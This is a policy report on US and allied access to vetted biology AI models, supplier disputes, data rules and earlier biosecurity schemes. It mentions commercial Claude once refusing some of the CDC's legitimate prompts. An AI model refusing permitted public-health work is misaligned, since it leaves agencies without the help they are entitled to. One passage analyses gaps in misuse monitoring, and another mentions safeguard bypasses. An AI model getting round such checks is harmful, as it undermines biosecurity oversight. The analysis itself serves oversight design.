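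To de-identify records by HIPAA's simplest method, the team must remove exact dates and most places smaller than a state, as well as patients' names. Without those dates and places, it can't work out who infected whom. HIPAA also allows a limited data set, which keeps dates and towns but requires an agreement on how the recipient will use the data. Raw sequencing files can also contain some of the patient's own DNA, which the laboratory should filter out before uploading the files.

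Unpublished outbreak data have less legal protection once they no longer identify anyone, so the contract matters more. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft of GSA's clause defined government data to include both what an agency submits and what the model produces. Under that definition, both the genome an agency submits and the model's conclusion about a mutation would belong to the government.

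Prompts and answers can also be public records. If a conversation with GPT-Rosalind leads the CDC to change its advice, the Federal Records Act probably requires the agency to keep the conversation, and a journalist could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The CDC could withhold patients' details and some internal deliberations. It couldn't excuse a missing record by saying OpenAI had deleted its copy, so an agency that uses OpenAI's models with zero data retention has to save its own copy.

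Classified threat assessments can't go into an ordinary commercial workspace. They need an approved system, and any supplier staff who see them need clearances. Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the company's lawsuit against the Defense Department. A company that began the process at the start of an outbreak would probably finish after the outbreak ended. Questions that are harmless individually can also be sensitive in bulk. A month of a defence laboratory's prompts could show which pathogens it is worried about and which it can't counter.

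### Monitoring that the company can't read

The same court order describes how Anthropic handled secrecy in Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security users. The safeguards in the commercial version detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Those in Claude Gov only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The company therefore has no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on military use.

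That would be a serious weakness in a model like GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which has no real-time blocking. If the model ran in a closed system like Claude Gov's, OpenAI also couldn't review suspicious use afterwards. The model's trained refusals would remain, but only people at the institution could notice a dishonest scientist. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked at an Army laboratory that failed to notice him.

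The agency could do the monitoring itself, using reviewers who have the right clearances and don't report to the scientists they check. The company could receive only the number of alerts and the broad type of each, but have the right to send its own cleared specialist to look at serious ones. This would give OpenAI less information than it gets from an ordinary customer, but much more than Anthropic gets from Claude Gov.

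A ban on training creates a smaller conflict. Companies improve their misuse filters by training them on real examples, and the most useful would be prompts that fooled the previous filter. If a contract forbids any training on government data, the company may have to leave out any such prompts in that data. An agency could consent to training for misuse filters only, after removing anything sensitive.

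### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's limits on military use led to the largest dispute so far between an AI company and a government customer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

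| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused publicly |
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any business with it |
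| 3–4 March | The department made the designation formal and notified Anthropic |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | The California court suspended the measures before it |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | The California court ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
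| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The government's position was that elected leaders and their officials decide how the military fights, and a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company's leaders had told him that officials would need to call for permission, in real time, to exceed one of its limits. If that is accurate, the objection is fair, and a health agency would have the same one during an outbreak.

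Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

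In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing before punishing it. The evidence that the company posed a security risk was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a doctored update. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as hostile, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

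The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under a different law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the military's national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in systems run by the department or its contractors. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority left it to the secretary to balance the risks of new technology.

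The two rulings can coexist for now. The Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban covering civilian agencies and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Her decision doesn't require any agency to buy from the company. The petition for rehearing was still pending in November. That month, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

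The administration wasn't united. Lin noted that the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos in April. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, according to Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

### What the dispute means for biodefense

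Health agencies had no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance, but they lost a supplier because of it. HHS announced that it was disabling its enterprise version of Claude. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies need that information before they lose a supplier. A contractor working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore and Los Alamos, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. It is unclear from the court order whether any of that work was biological.

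In 2025, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The government's lawyers still referred to the incident repeatedly in the case. Lawfare describes their broader concern as undisclosed guardrails that reflect the company's private morality. Government lawyers can therefore use a biosafety filter's mistake as evidence in court that its maker can't be trusted.

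That is a good reason to put the limits in writing. A biodefense contract could list the kinds of work the model will refuse and let the agency test the model on sample questions before accepting it. The contract could also name someone at the company who can correct a mistaken refusal at any hour.

It is less clear how "any lawful use" would apply to biology. Hegseth's order covers every Defense Department contract to buy AI services, which would seem to include any contract for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI forbids dangerous gain-of-function research, some of which may be lawful for a defence laboratory. If the department insisted on the "any lawful use" wording, OpenAI might have to drop the ban from the contract, although the model could still refuse such requests.

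OpenAI is probably in a better position than Anthropic was, because it took its definition from a presidential order instead of writing its own. The government would find it awkward to call its own definition a private company's morality. But OpenAI's limit could weaken whenever a president rewrites the order.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also affect agencies outside the military. The head of any federal executive agency can use section 4713, so a health secretary could try to exclude an AI supplier in the same way. In its petition, Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

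A laboratory with both military and civilian funding would have to choose between keeping Mythos for its civilian projects and using another model for its military ones, or dropping Mythos to avoid mistakes. The planned transfer of up to $2 billion in biodefense money from the NIH to the Pentagon could put more laboratories in this position.

### Depending on one supplier

An agency becomes dependent on one model gradually, as staff build their routines around it. Suppose a laboratory has 40 regular analyses that use GPT-Rosalind, each would take 50 hours to rebuild and check on a rival model, and staff time costs $80 an hour. Switching would take 2,000 hours and cost $160,000. OpenAI could then charge up to $160,000 a year more than a rival before the laboratory could recover the cost of switching within a year.

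The delay could matter more than the money. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to move everything, and an outbreak that doubled weekly would grow 32-fold in that time. The laboratory would move its most urgent analyses first and could do some of the work by hand, but its staff would be learning a new tool when they had the least time to spare.

| Event | What the agency could lose | What would help |
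|---|---|---|
| The company suspends access | The tool, perhaps during an outbreak | Written notice and time to fix the problem, unless there are signs of serious misuse |
| The government takes the model offline | The tool, with nothing the supplier can do | A second supplier that has already approved the agency |
| The price rises | Its budget or its routines | Fixed prices for optional later years |
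| The company replaces the model | Confidence in results it had already checked | A fixed version for an agreed period, with notice and time to test the next one |
| The contract ends | Prompts, records and custom tools | Export in a usable format and help with the move |

Federal contracts already contain some of this protection. The standard terms for commercial products require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and a common option lets the government extend a service for up to six months at the contract's rates. Both are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right, in its published biology terms, to suspend access at its sole discretion. An agency should settle which term prevails before it signs. OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the power to cut off a user who seems to be planning harm, but it doesn't need that power to deal with a late form or a fee dispute.

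How the company delivers the model may matter as much as the contract. Anthropic can't switch off the copies of Claude installed on the Defense Department's systems, whereas it shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone in June. An installed copy would probably keep running through a similar suspension, although the agency might still have to stop using it if an order covered the agency itself. But the company can't quickly repair an installed copy, so if someone found a way around the biology safeguards, the weakness would remain until the agency replaced the model.

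The surest fallback is an open model run on the agency's own computers, because no company can withdraw it or change its price. It would probably be weaker than GPT-Rosalind, but it would keep basic work going. GSA's clause could make this harder. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the June draft partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen would also fall outside the first draft's definition of American AI. An agency that wants an open model in reserve should therefore choose one its contracts allow and periodically run a real analysis on it to check that it works.

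## What access do allies and other countries get?

Unlike an American agency, an agency outside the United States relies on a foreign supplier, and a foreign government can order that supplier to cut off the agency's access.

### Who counts as an ally

In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to the US government and "allied partners", but didn't list the eligible countries or say how it would decide which ones qualify. Of the three institutions OpenAI named alongside the offer, only CEPI is based outside the US, in Oslo. CEPI isn't a state, which makes it an odd example of an ally. Norway and India founded it in 2017 with the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum, and it funds vaccine work in many countries. The announcement doesn't name any foreign health ministry, public-health agency or defence laboratory.

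The definition matters because the obvious candidates cover different countries. NATO membership would leave out Japan and Australia. The Five Eyes intelligence partnership includes Australia but leaves out Japan, France and Germany. The formal US list of major non-NATO allies includes Japan, Australia and, since 2024, Kenya. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where the Ebola outbreak was under way when OpenAI made the offer, aren't in any of the three groups.

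The ordinary route for institutions has become much more open than the government one. OpenAI judges applicants on their research, governance and security, and its criteria don't mention nationality. At first only American customers could use the model, but that restriction lasted less than two months. Over the same period, Anthropic's Mythos became harder for foreigners to get.

| Period in 2026 | GPT-Rosalind outside the US | Mythos outside the US |
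|---|---|---|
| Mid-April to early June | Closed until 29 May, then open to allied partners and to developers of defensive tools | Cybersecurity partners; one expansion added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries |
| Rest of June | Eligible organisations worldwide, as a research preview | Barred to foreign nationals from 12 June |
| July and August | No change | Mainly US organisations |
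| September | Regular product for eligible organisations worldwide | Mythos 5.1, for a small set of vetted organisations |
| October and November | Version 6, for a limited set of approved organisations | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, which can apply |

For GPT-Rosalind, even "worldwide" has limits, since OpenAI doesn't offer its services in some countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic's position is less clear because it now invites life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 but doesn't state a nationality rule. It set up the biology programme with the US government, so a laboratory outside the United States can't tell whether it is eligible until it applies.

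OpenAI still offers its most generous university terms, the Rosalind Academic Plan, only to American universities. Its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* programme is open to faculty and postdoctoral researchers in any supported country who have published in their field in the past three years, but it offers ChatGPT, not GPT-Rosalind. To use GPT-Rosalind, a virologist at a Ugandan university therefore needs an institution with a business contract or a project that qualifies for Rosalind Biodefense.

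### What Britain has agreed with the companies

Britain has closer ties to American AI companies than almost any other country, so it is a good test of what an ally can get. It has signed several memoranda of understanding with them, which are statements of intent rather than purchase contracts.

- The memorandum with Anthropic, from February 2025, is about using Claude to improve public services. Anthropic has since worked on an assistant for job seekers on the government's website.
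- The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI mentions justice, defence, security and education as areas where the government might use its models.
- Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific tools.

The Google agreement comes closest to providing access to AI tools for biology. One of the tools, AlphaGenome, predicts how a change in DNA affects the activity of nearby genes. Google DeepMind trained it on human and mouse DNA, so an outbreak team wouldn't learn much from it about a mutation in a virus. Another, AI co-scientist, searches the literature and generates hypotheses, and could be more useful to a public-health laboratory. All three memoranda are older than GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's verification programme, and a promise to explore uses of AI in government doesn't commit a company to give a particular laboratory access to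 either.

Neither OpenAI's May announcement nor its June action plan mentions the UK Health Security Agency or the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down. Anthropic hasn't named any of the life scientists it has admitted. There is no public evidence that either British body is using a vetted model, though either may be doing so quietly, and Porton Down would have good reasons for secrecy.

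In 2025, scientists at the Health Security Agency released PubHealthBench, a set of more than 8,000 questions based on British public-health guidance. The best commercial models got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but none scored above 75% when they had to write their own answers. The second result is more worrying for the agency because members of the public ask chatbots questions in their own words. Those models are now well over a year old, but the agency could run the same test on GPT-Rosalind or Mythos if it got access.

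The AI Security Institute's access doesn't fill this gap, because it is only for testing. Its staff might spend weeks studying how a model answers questions about viruses without anyone at the Health Security Agency being able to use it. The institute is the only British body named in OpenAI's May announcement, which mentions it as a partner in the company's safety work.

### How secure is an ally's access?

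Two episodes in 2026 showed how little control Britain has over either kind of access. The first was the June export restriction. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption, and that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026), which relays another outlet's report, says the refusal also applied to the other G7 countries. These reports are thin evidence about the diplomacy, but the order itself made no exception for allies.

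In the second, the company made the choice. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, its September model, before release, although similar American organisations got it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The timing was unfortunate for biosecurity, because Mythos 5.1 was the model with which Anthropic began admitting life scientists, and British officials had not been able to run their own test before its release. The gap doesn't seem to have lasted, since the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

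*Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the US government. That seems right, and it applies at least as much to a health agency. The institute can offer the companies something in return, because its testers find weaknesses that the companies want to repair, while a health agency is mostly just another customer.

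Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concludes that Britain can't rely on allies and should fund its own start-ups and build more of the technology itself. That might make sense for the whole economy, but it would be a slow and expensive way to help one laboratory at Porton Down. For biodefense, a cheaper first step would be a written agreement that the US government won't cut off named health and defence laboratories without notice under any future restriction. The June order had no such exception, and adding one during an emergency is evidently difficult.

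Other allies have agreements too. Japan's Digital Agency announced in October 2025 that it would offer OpenAI's technology to government staff, and Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic in 2026 that came with money for medical research using Claude. Both agreements involve the companies' general models and aren't evidence that a Japanese or Australian health agency has access to GPT-Rosalind or Mythos.

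### Outbreaks often start where laboratories are weakest

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in a Guinean village in December 2013, and the virus spread for about three months before laboratories in Europe identified it in March 2014. The delay arose because no nearby laboratory was looking for Ebola, which nobody expected in that part of Africa, not because Guinea's doctors lacked an AI model.

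A team in that position today would do badly in OpenAI's governance and security checks for GPT-Rosalind. The company's action plan also favours government institutions that can validate the science, protect sensitive data and connect findings to public-health work. A national laboratory in a rich country probably already does most of this.

Small disadvantages compound when an applicant has to meet several requirements. Suppose there are four independent requirements. A well-funded institute with a 90% chance of meeting each would meet all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while a poorer laboratory with a 60% chance on each would do so only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The laboratory is two-thirds as likely as the institute to meet any one requirement, but only about a fifth as likely to meet them all. In practice the gap would be smaller because the requirements overlap. For example, a laboratory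 with a good security officer will probably also have good access controls.

OpenAI's conditions for access happen to exclude the places where early detection would help most, but loosening them would create a security risk. An attacker would target the approved institution with the weakest security, and an account stolen there could be used from anywhere. A virus released in one country can also spread to others.

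A country's income is a poor guide to whether its laboratories can be trusted with access or would benefit from it. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, before any rich country did. Several African institutes have sequenced dangerous viruses for years and would probably pass a fair review. For them, the obstacles may be the contract, the price and uncertainty over who counts as an ally.

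### Is access to a model a "benefit"?

Countries have argued for years about what they should get in return for reporting a new pathogen. In 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is partly meant to settle that dispute.

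Article 12 of the agreement creates the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests it makes against that pathogen. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production and provide the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

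The agreement leaves the details to an annex, which the Assembly wanted by May 2026. That spring, negotiators were still divided over whether companies should have to sign a standard contract before using shared material, whether people should be able to download sequences anonymously, and what companies would owe outside a full pandemic emergency. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it, so its sharing duties don't yet bind anyone.

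Even if the 20% rule were in force, it wouldn't cover GPT-Rosalind, which isn't a vaccine, drug or test. But Article 12 also allows for other benefits, including training, technical help, research cooperation and technology transfer on terms both sides accept. Access to a model could count as one of these benefits if the WHO and the company signed a contract for it.

An AI company might have a reason to sign, because developers of biology models want new sequences to train and test on, and the countries with outbreaks have them. A contract could allow that use in return for giving the laboratories that supplied the data access to the models. This would also cost less than sharing vaccines. Sending a dose to Kampala leaves one fewer for London, but answering a question from Kampala takes only some computing time. The main expense is verifying who the users are.

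Access has serious weaknesses as a benefit, though. A company can switch off a model in an evening, as Anthropic did in June, whereas nobody can take back an injected vaccine. The US government left the WHO in January 2026 and isn't bound by the agreement, so an American export order could override whatever a company had promised. A model also doesn't protect anyone by itself. If the annex let companies count access towards what they owe, a country could supply the samples, receive a year of GPT-Rosalind, and still have to wait for vaccines, so companies should provide access in addition to the doses.

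Similar bargains are possible outside the WHO, because the United States has been negotiating health agreements with individual African governments. Zimbabwe broke off its talks in February 2026, turning down about $367 million over five years. It objected that it would have to share biological samples without any guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines, a concern that an offer of AI access wouldn't have addressed.

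Countries that hope to trade their data face a further problem, because a laboratory that uploads an unpublished genome to an American company's model sends it abroad before anyone has agreed what it is worth. OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but its enterprise protections don't automatically cover every kind of account. A health ministry would want the protection against training written into its own contract.

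### Ways to widen access

The easiest way to start extending access to poorer countries is through CEPI, which OpenAI has already approved. CEPI works with vaccine developers in those countries and could use the model on their behalf. But it can't pass its access on to them, because OpenAI's approvals "cover internal work by authorized personnel". A CEPI-funded vaccine developer in Senegal would need its own approval or would have to send its questions to CEPI's staff. CEPI also concentrates on vaccines, so working through it would do little for a laboratory tracing who infected whom.

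The WHO has the broader mission, and almost every country belongs to it. It could vouch for laboratories it knows well, so a company in San Francisco wouldn't have to judge an institute in Kinshasa by its application form alone. But the US government has left the WHO and is unlikely to want it deciding who gets access to American models. A company that relied on the WHO's endorsement would also still need its own way to detect misuse.

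A regional hub looks more practical. One well-secured institute in a country such as Nigeria or South Africa could pass the review, and laboratories in neighbouring countries could send it their data. Its staff would use the model and return the analysis, which seems compatible with the rule on internal work. A hub needs one security officer and one contract instead of ten, and OpenAI would have one organisation to monitor. OpenAI's managed workspace could also take over some of the technical work.

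Ten countries may need a hub's help in the same week, and the hub's own government might want its samples done first. Some countries will be as reluctant to send sensitive data to a neighbour as to an American company. An agreement made before an outbreak should settle these issues, including whose samples go first and who owns the results. OpenAI would also have to confirm that working for ten governments falls within the hub's approved purpose.

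Much of the work doesn't need a vetted model. In 2015, scientists carried a portable sequencing laboratory to Guinea in airline luggage and sequenced 142 Ebola genomes there, in some cases within a day of receiving the sample. Free software such as Nextstrain can show how the viruses in a set of samples are related. OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace with tools for checking sequencing files, doesn't require access to GPT-Rosalind.

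Open models can also handle some of the routine reading. In 2024, researchers at the UK Health Security Agency tested language models on tasks such as classifying and extracting public-health information from text. A freely downloadable Llama model did about as well as GPT-4 on the 12 tasks where they compared the two. Running such a model in the laboratory also keeps patient records in the building, but it requires a powerful computer, reliable electricity and someone to maintain the system.

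For the outbreak team with twenty samples, this would probably be enough to trace who infected whom and to check whether the standard test still matches the virus. The question about vaccine protection is the most likely to need a vetted model, and a hub could answer it. Splitting the work this way would keep strict review for the few questions that justify it. A donor with a limited budget should probably pay for the sequencer, its chemicals and a trained technician before paying for access to GPT-Rosalind.

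## How do these arrangements compare with earlier biosecurity partnerships?

Governments shared biodefense work with private organisations long before frontier models existed. They have paid companies to develop vaccines, licensed universities to keep anthrax, and relied on DNA suppliers to turn away suspicious customers. The people who ran those schemes also had to decide whom to trust, and they sometimes got it badly wrong.

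### Project BioShield and BARDA

A company that develops a smallpox drug has almost no ordinary customers, because nobody has caught the disease since 1978. Congress tried to solve this problem with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy countermeasures for the national stockpile. The Department of Homeland Security first had to identify an agent as a material threat. The health department then decided which countermeasures the country needed and chose among companies' proposals. Since 2014 the programme has depended on yearly funding from Congress, recently about $800 million.

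Project BioShield's first big contract failed. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would get the money only on delivery, so it had to finance development itself. It then ran into problems with the vaccine's stability and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The department cancelled the contract in December 2006 without receiving any doses. The Government Accountability Office concluded that officials had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting it.

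Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in December 2006 and allowed it to pay companies as they reached milestones. By 2014, Project BioShield had added about a dozen products to the Strategic National Stockpile. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration approved tecovirimat, the first drug it had approved for smallpox. BARDA had supported the drug's development.

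Even this success is hard to judge. Nobody could test tecovirimat on people with smallpox, so the FDA relied on animal studies for evidence that it worked. Researchers later tried it on patients with mpox, a related disease, and it didn't speed recovery in two trials reported in 2024. The drug may still work against smallpox, but the country can't find out unless there is an outbreak. Measuring what GPT-Rosalind adds to preparedness is similarly difficult.

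### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The health and defence departments ran it together under existing contracting powers and the Defense Production Act, without a dedicated statute, and spent about $18 billion. They backed six vaccine candidates based on different technologies, expecting some to fail, and bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This let companies start large-scale production during the trials, while the FDA judged safety and effectiveness separately.

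Two vaccines had emergency authorisation by 18 December 2020, which was unusually fast, but delivery was slow at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but health workers had given only about 2.8 million doses by 30 December. The government also routed about $6 billion of contracts through a private intermediary, which made their terms harder for the public to obtain.

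The worst manufacturing failure was at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, which had a $628 million order to make vaccines for the programme. In June 2020 a Warp Speed official warned about the plant's staffing and quality control. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found through quality-control tests that Emergent had contaminated a batch of the company's vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later put the total loss at nearly 400 million doses. The government had spotted the weakness early, but it had few other plants it could use. An agency that depends on one AI supplier could ignore a bad inspection for the same reason.

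Warp Speed also depended on a law that shielded manufacturers from most of the legal risk. Under the PREP Act of 2005, people injured by a covered countermeasure generally can't sue its maker unless there was willful misconduct. They can apply to a federal fund instead, but by mid-2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of the more than 13,000 people with COVID-related claims.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

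Some older schemes grant permission rather than funding. Under a law Congress passed in 2002, after the anthrax letters, the CDC and the Agriculture Department register every laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Applicants must list the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit the laboratory, and the FBI checks the people listed. The government pays for the checks and inspections, while the laboratory pays for its own security and paperwork. Violations can lead to fines or prison.

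At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people, according to its annual report. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and referred 14 matters to the FBI, but didn't suspend or revoke any registrations. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a category that includes a worker's exposure inside the laboratory. None of the releases made anyone ill.

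The FBI's check is an electronic search of records, and an approval lasts three years. In 2024 the check identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, about one for every 234 approvals. Immigration status was the most common reason, in seven cases. A records search can't detect a person's intentions, and it would probably have cleared the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents must therefore also assess their staff's suitability, and keep doing so after they grant access.

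Registration with the Federal Select Agent Program can take years. Three institutions applied in 2024, and officials also had 12 applications pending from earlier years, including two from 2019. By the end of 2024, officials had approved seven of the 15, applicants had withdrawn two, and six were still pending. Inspected laboratories have a better idea of when they will hear back, because the program aims to issue final inspection reports within 30 business days.

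The programme's best-known failure happened at a Defense Department laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In May 2015 the department learned that the laboratory had been sending out live anthrax that staff believed they had killed. It made 575 such shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Throughout that time it was registered, had approved staff and was regularly inspected, but a commercial laboratory in Maryland noticed the problem. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office criticised the programme's lack of independence, because the departments that run it also own some of the laboratories it regulates.

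### Screening by DNA suppliers

DNA suppliers started with voluntary screening codes. In 2009 several large companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them. The US government published guidance the next year, but no company had to follow it, so suppliers that skipped screening could save money over competitors that paid for it.

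When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers in 2023, 36 filled orders that good screening should have stopped. The advocacy group ARI (2026) cites tests in which several American companies sent fragments of regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

The White House finally replaced the 2024 screening rule on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The main duties, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes them, are these:

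- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that NIST has tested for every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA.
- They must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

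Violating the policy can cost a researcher's institution its federal funding immediately and make it ineligible for up to five years. That penalty is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary code, but it works only on people who want federal money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding, and that a future administration could rewrite the policy.

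*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on an article in *Science*, reports that scientists welcomed the change but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that the policy doesn't cover short sequences or privately funded buyers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that laboratories already own many benchtop machines, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in an outbreak from any source. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

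A Senate bill would close the largest gap. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could also raise standards abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the US market.

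### CEPI's access clauses

CEPI has experts review developers' proposals and writes its conditions into the contracts. It can't license or punish anyone. Developers that take its money promise to make the resulting vaccine available at an affordable price to the people who need it first. If a developer can't or won't do so, many of the contracts give CEPI a "public health licence" to have someone else make the vaccine. CEPI's first access policy, from 2017, was detailed, but CEPI adopted a shorter, vaguer one in 2018 after drug companies objected.

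During the pandemic, CEPI helped lead COVAX, a scheme to share COVID-19 vaccines among countries. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half that. Its total reached nearly two billion by the end of 2023, when many countries no longer urgently needed the doses.

The limits of an access clause were clearest with Moderna, where the clause gave CEPI little influence over who got vaccinated first. In early 2020 CEPI paid about $1 million towards the company's first trial doses, and Moderna accepted CEPI's access principles. The US government then put $955 million into developing the vaccine, and rich countries bought most of the early supply. Moderna didn't sign a supply agreement with COVAX until May 2021, and by October of that year low-income countries had received only about a million of its doses.

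With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI sets the conditions that CEPI must meet. OpenAI's May announcement contains no commitment on how long CEPI can keep using the model or what happens if OpenAI withdraws it.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who vets whom | What they share | Who pays | Who is liable | What the public can see | Who can revoke or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioShield and BARDA | Officials vet companies | Money and technical help | Taxpayers | Makers of covered products have broad immunity | Awards and audits; contracts often with deletions | The agency can cancel; losing bidders can often protest |
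| Operation Warp Speed | Officials vet companies | Money, logistics and priority for supplies | Taxpayers | The same immunity | Total spending; many contract terms only late or in part | The government can cancel; few routes for losing companies |
| Select Agent Program | Two departments vet laboratories; the FBI vets people | Permission to hold pathogens and toxins | Government for checks; laboratories for compliance | The laboratory and its staff face penalties | Yearly totals, but not the laboratories' names | The departments can revoke; laboratories and individuals can appeal |
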